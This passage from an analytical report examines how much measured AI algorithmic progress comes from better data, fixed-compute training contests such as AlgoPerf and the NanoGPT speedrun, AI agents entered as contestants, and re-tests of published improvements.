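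OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its own models on unseen code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The scores are comparable because the test text stayed the same, even though the training data changed. But a model trained on more code would do better on this test, regardless of what else it had learned. The trend also combines the effects of compute, data and methods, so the faster fall doesn't show which of them sped up. Because the rate changed in early 2026, a study ending in 2025 may be a poor guide to 2026.

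### How much algorithmic progress may be better data

Statistical studies usually count better data as algorithmic progress. The experiments allow some rough estimates of how much of that progress is really data:

| Basis of the estimate | Period | Saving from better data | Total saving | Data's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's allowance for data, small training runs | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 76-fold | 25% |
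| The same allowance, with Ho and colleagues' total | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 22,000-fold | 11% |
| Patel and Han's experiment | 2019–2025 | 7-fold | 15-fold | 72% |
| The same data saving, if methods improved 3-fold a year | 2019–2025 | 7-fold | 729-fold | 30% |

The 7-fold figure is data's share of the joint saving in the Shapley decomposition. The MIT researchers treat 3-fold as an upper estimate for data and call it highly uncertain, so they leave it out of their main total. They note that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

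Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the periods they cover. The period since 2012 includes the move from LSTMs to transformers, which saved so much compute in large runs that data looks minor by comparison. By 2019 the transformer was already in use, and later changes to its design saved much less. Better data could therefore account for a small part of the progress since 2012 but most of the progress since 2019.

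The last row shows why the 72% shouldn't be read too broadly. If the statistical estimate of a threefold improvement each year is right, the experiment captured well under half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from methods that work best in large runs, or from kinds of data that the experiment left out. Better data plausibly accounts for between a third and three-quarters of measured algorithmic progress since 2019, but nobody has tested this with large models.

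Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks most of the improvement in efficiency comes from data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold improvement each year would make it about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain that. But he isn't sure that data explains it either, because some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress.

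Patel and Han's experiment has one omission larger than any other, which is synthetic text, written by other models. Most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive. Synthetic text could add to the supply, but the compute used to generate it is easy to leave out of the total, as with Microsoft's Phi models.

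AI companies also pay people to create data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply this data, at around $1 billion each, most of it from large AI laboratories. Experts write questions and worked answers aimed at specific abilities. If AI companies choose those abilities because public benchmarks test them, benchmarks have influenced part of what is counted as algorithmic progress. But the companies might have bought much the same data without any public benchmark if they were choosing abilities that customers want. Comparing their orders to suppliers before and after a major benchmark appeared would help show which explanation is right.

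## Contests at fixed computing power and re-tests of winners

DataComp-LM lets entrants change only the data, but other contests fix the hardware and let entrants change the method. These fixed-hardware contests come closest to measuring what competition on a benchmark produces without better hardware.

### AlgoPerf

The AlgoPerf benchmark compares training algorithms, mainly optimisers. Dahl and colleagues proposed it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) because they believed progress on these algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing common test. Researchers had often compared a new algorithm with a badly tuned old one, or had changed the network as well as the algorithm.

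The contest has eight tasks, including recognising pictures, transcribing speech and translating text. Each task has a fixed network, a fixed dataset and a target score, and the algorithm that reaches the target fastest on a machine with eight V100 GPUs does best. Entrants can change how the algorithm updates the parameters, what it stores between updates, which examples it uses and how many it processes at once. After entries closed, the organisers made small changes to some of the networks to catch algorithms that worked only on the published versions.

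In one division, the organisers tune each algorithm by trying five settings from a range the entrant specifies and keeping the fastest. They do this five times and take the median. In the other division, the algorithm must find its own settings, and the time it spends searching counts against it.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the first division, five entries beat the baseline, a tuned version of the widely used Adam optimiser. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, needed 28% less time on average, making it about 1.4 times as fast. In the second division, only one entry beat its baseline, by about 8%.

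If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer with a fixed budget would get the same 1.4-fold gain from better chips in about ten months. The largest developers increase their training compute 1.4-fold in about eleven weeks.

Results also varied a lot around the average. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. It won because it did reasonably well on nearly every task. On one of the image recognition tasks, only a single entry reached the target reliably.

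Distributed Shampoo's designers had described versions of it in 2020 and 2023, so the contest selected a method that already existed. This gives some support to Dahl and colleagues' complaint, because Adam had remained the usual choice while a faster alternative was available. But the 2023 work made Shampoo easier to run on many GPUs, so the lack of a test was probably not the only obstacle to its earlier use.

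Even a contest with fixed hardware takes a lot of compute to judge. Kasimbeg and colleagues used about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines to score the entries, or more than five and a half years on one machine. They also had to make the contest fair to entrants using different software. Before they adopted newer features, the same training task could run up to 60% slower in one programming framework than in another, a bigger difference than the winner's lead over the baseline.

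### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. Entrants can change the network, the optimiser and the software. They started from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

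| Date | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

Training on the same type of machine became about 400 times faster in two and a half years. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times for 2025, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the latest.

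Most of the speedup from the contest's first 77 records came from ideas that originated outside it. METR (2026) classified these records, which together made training 31 times faster, by where their main ideas came from. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and techniques that they adapted contributed 3.0. Ideas that originated in the contest contributed 1.6, or about 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. One record made training about 30% faster almost entirely by switching to a newly released library.

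Much of the early progress was therefore catching up. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach averages the gain with data and model size held fixed over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared, and gets about 1.6-fold a year. If frontier compute grows 5-fold a year, methods improving 1.6-fold a year would supply about 23% of the growth in effective compute. The estimate leaves out gains from better data and from methods that work best in large training runs.

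Catching up still took work, and a public record gave people a reason to do it. It also showed them which of many published techniques worked well together.

The later records are better evidence of what competition can produce, because entrants had already used most of the obvious techniques. From January 2025 to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, making training about 2.3 times as fast, and no single contribution cut the time by more than 8%. Over the same period, cheaper hardware would have given a fixed budget about 1.7 times as much compute.

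METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated in its July report (METR, 2026) that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The estimates of working time are rough and leave out most of the outside research that the entrants drew on.

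The October record shows how hard it is to hold compute and data constant. The contest machine also has ordinary processors, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table, from 37 billion tokens of text, of which tokens usually follow a given short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. On a few test passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

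The hints cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional reduction than all the other records since January 2025 combined. But the entry also used processing power its rivals had left idle, and far more text than the network trained on. It is a clever solution to the contest's task, but it doesn't mean the network learns six times as fast from the same text.

### Which gains carried over to large models

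The speedrun's best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser used in its third record. Most of a network's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, and a few patterns of change usually dominate the adjustment to each table. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong, using a short series of multiplications that GPUs can do quickly. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

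Their decision is good evidence that Muon is useful at large scale, but it doesn't show how much compute they saved. Wen and colleagues, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), found that the advantage of the best new optimisers, including Muon, shrank as models grew. These optimisers trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW, the standard choice, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as efficiently. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute.

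Wen and colleagues did not test models as large as Kimi K2, so the advantage could level off instead of disappearing. Even a 1.1-fold gain would save about $4.5 million on a $50 million training run.

The speedrun's other gains carried over at least partly to larger models. Most of the progress on the contest's second track, which uses a model of 350 million parameters, came from reusing methods from the small track. Gundlach reports that the gains look similar, though slightly smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters. None of the methods clearly becomes much more useful with scale, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some probably won't work in larger models.

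Some records came from changes that would hardly help anyone outside the contest. One entrant saved half a second by limiting the number of documents per batch to suit the contest's text. Another saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible continuations during the final test. These changes are legitimate in a race, but adding up the gains from every record would overstate the progress in training methods.

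### AI agents as contestants

Contests like these suit AI agents because a computer can check the result within minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for a speedrun record and had to reproduce the next improvement. The best models available at the time struggled, even with detailed hints about what to change.

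Within a year, agents were helping to set records. METR counts four official records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person. In one case, the agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR rates the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderately deep, but says they look much like recent human contributions.

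In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect gave agents much more freedom. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for about two weeks on a track where entrants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. Entrants keep the network and data fixed and change only the optimiser and related settings. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

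That is a reduction of only 2%, and the agents relied heavily on other people's ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Opus's record used Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that another contestant had published while the agents were working. Opus found the variant only after its operators restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries. This supports Donoho's argument about shared code, since the agents made much better use of published ideas than of their own.

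METR tested six models on the main speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about half to three-fifths of these speedups, and described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

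At METR's estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, spending $10,000 on human work would have bought about 4%. But if human work actually cost $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been the better investment, at least before accounting for the maintainer's objections. METR also thinks its agents ran too many experiments. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

Newer models did much better. In August 2026, Prime Intellect compared 18 models on the optimiser track in 153 runs, each with eight H200 GPUs, as it describes in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* start from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and by then people had lowered their record to 2,600:

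| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in the first day and twice as much by the end of its run, which lasted almost nine days. No model reached the human record, but the results show that running an agent for longer can produce a better training method.

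In these runs, the contributions of compute, methods and benchmarks are hard to separate. The agent uses compute for its own reasoning and for thousands of experiments, and the benchmark scores each experiment. This produces a method that lets later models train with less compute. If other developers adopt the method, a statistical study would count the saving as algorithmic progress, although the agent found the method largely by using compute. Without a score, the agent could not tell which experiments worked. As with bricklaying and mixing mortar in Lewontin's example, neither the score nor the compute would produce the result alone.

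A private score would have served the same purpose. In the Prime Intellect runs, the public contest added a supply of other people's ideas, which the agents still needed.

The agents also kept adding components to their methods and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove components one at a time and readjust the settings, Claude's record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record. A winning entry can evidently contain parts that make it worse, and so can methods that people publish.

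### Re-tests of published improvements

Researchers have repeatedly taken improvements that looked convincing in separate papers and retested them under common conditions. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, using automatic search to find good settings for each. The newer designs had seemed better in their own papers, but the LSTM beat both when all three were tuned equally.

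Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested metric learning methods in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together, which is useful for searching pictures or matching faces. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and his colleagues gave each method 50 rounds of automatic tuning and found that the real improvement was "marginal at best". Some of the original papers had used a stronger network for the new method than for the old one, or had chosen settings by looking at test scores.

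In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of changes to the transformer in the same software, mostly with the same settings. Few made a meaningful difference. Many of those that did were minor or had originally been developed in the same software. SwiGLU, which reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.17 in the MIT ablations, was among the changes that helped.

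The most recent of these re-tests is Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimisers. Papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as AdamW, but the comparison found a 1.1-fold advantage in the largest models. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a seventh and just over a quarter of the claimed gain.

| Re-test | Methods | Tuning | How much of the claimed gain survived |
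|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, 2017 | 3 network designs | Automatic search for each | None; the oldest design won |
| Musgrave and colleagues, 2020 | More than a dozen training objectives | 50 rounds of automatic search for each | Very little |
| Narang and colleagues, 2021 | Dozens of transformer changes | Mostly the same settings for all | Little or none for most changes |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 10 optimisers | Careful search for each, at several model sizes | A 1.4-fold advantage in small models and 1.1-fold in larger ones |

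Different approaches to tuning can favour different methods. Narang and colleagues may have rejected some changes that would have worked with other settings. But a change that helps only after a lot of tuning is less useful in practice, and a simple comparison doesn't count the compute used to find the right settings.

Unequal tuning explains much of the lost improvement. The inventor of a method has a strong reason to find good settings for it and much less reason to do the same for its rival. Wen and colleagues found that the best settings for one optimiser can be poor for another, so using the same settings for both may also be unfair. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls. Prime Intellect saw GPT-5.5 mistakenly stop runs before that stage.

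These results count against the idea that every published record moved a field forward. Suppose 20 papers each report a 2% gain, but only five of the gains are real. Compounding all 20 gives a 49% improvement, while compounding the five real ones gives about 10%. Benchmark competition may also have led researchers to spend years on the other 15, and progress charts leave out that lost time.

### Why rankings can still hold

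The re-tests seem to conflict with Hardt's main evidence for benchmarks, which is that models that do better on one dataset usually do better on another. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset about the size of ImageNet but with very different pictures and categories. They retrained well-known networks from the ImageNet years on it and found that the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the six methods also brought similar improvements on both datasets.

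Because the networks were trained from scratch on the new pictures, the test shows that the designs were better in general, not just on ImageNet. It doesn't show that researchers needed ImageNet to find them. They might have found the same designs by competing on ImageNot during those years, which suggests that having a reasonable benchmark mattered more than which one it was.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures and ran existing ImageNet models on them without retraining. On one version of the new test, the 13 models that had ranked highest on the original lost between half a percentage point and one percentage point of accuracy. Four kept the same rank, and the other nine each moved by one place.

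The models that changed rank had originally scored almost the same as their neighbours. The first two both scored 96.2% on the original test, then swapped places on the new one with 95.6% and 95.7%. AlexNet scored about 79% on the original test, so luck could not plausibly have put it above either of them.

Such changes often erase small differences between methods but not large ones. Suppose chance typically moves each model's score by 0.3 points, and ten groups each test a modification that has no effect. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one modification will appear to beat the old method by 0.3 points or more. But a new method that is really 5 points better will almost never appear worse. Over a decade, a field can therefore identify its big advances correctly while many of the papers in between report improvements that are due to chance.

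Freiesleben and Zezulka give another reason to distrust small differences in ImageNet scores. They cite an estimate that about a fifth of its pictures have more than one plausible label. Near the top of the ranking, a model may gain a fraction of a point by predicting which label the dataset's makers preferred.

But a large reported gain isn't enough, as metric learning shows. Papers in that field reported enormous gains that mostly disappeared when the methods were compared fairly. ImageNet's leading designs, by contrast, had beaten strong rivals that other teams had tuned to win. A shared dataset helps only if someone also makes sure the old method is tested fairly.

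Small gains can also be reliable when the rules are strict enough. The speedrun's later entrants more than halved the training time through contributions that mostly saved 1% or 2% each. They could build on these gains because every entry runs on the same kind of machine and repeated runs must show that it reaches the target. METR needed more than 40 repeat measurements of some of its agents' solutions to separate real improvements from luck. For most papers, researchers repeat their experiments fewer times, partly because each repeat takes compute.

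The ImageNot result doesn't automatically apply to today's language models, because the networks in that experiment all trained on the same pictures. Language models train on different text from one another, and some have trained for the test task.

### What competitors would have found anyway

To measure the effect of a contest at fixed computing power, one would have to subtract what people would have found without it from what they found while competing. The speedrun's ten most productive contributors made 90% of the total improvement, so the contest's effect depends heavily on how those ten would otherwise have spent their time.

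Muon is the hardest case to judge. Jordan and his collaborators developed it for small training runs where they could test an idea in minutes, and they could use the speedrun to show publicly that it worked. But Distributed Shampoo already used a similar approach, adjusting whole tables of parameters rather than treating each number separately, so someone else might have developed Muon from it. Developers of large models would also have had good reason to look for a better optimiser, since even a small saving is worth millions of dollars to them.

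Researchers could use AI agents to run an experiment that would be nearly impossible with people. They could start many copies of the same agent with the same code and compute, then split them into groups. One group would see a public leaderboard with other contestants' methods, while agents in a second group would see only their own scores. If the first group found better methods on average, the difference would measure the value of the public contest. A third group, given the leaderboard's code but no ranking, would show how much of that value came from sharing alone. The agents' training data would have to exclude information about the winning entries. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, it found that their training data had included later records.
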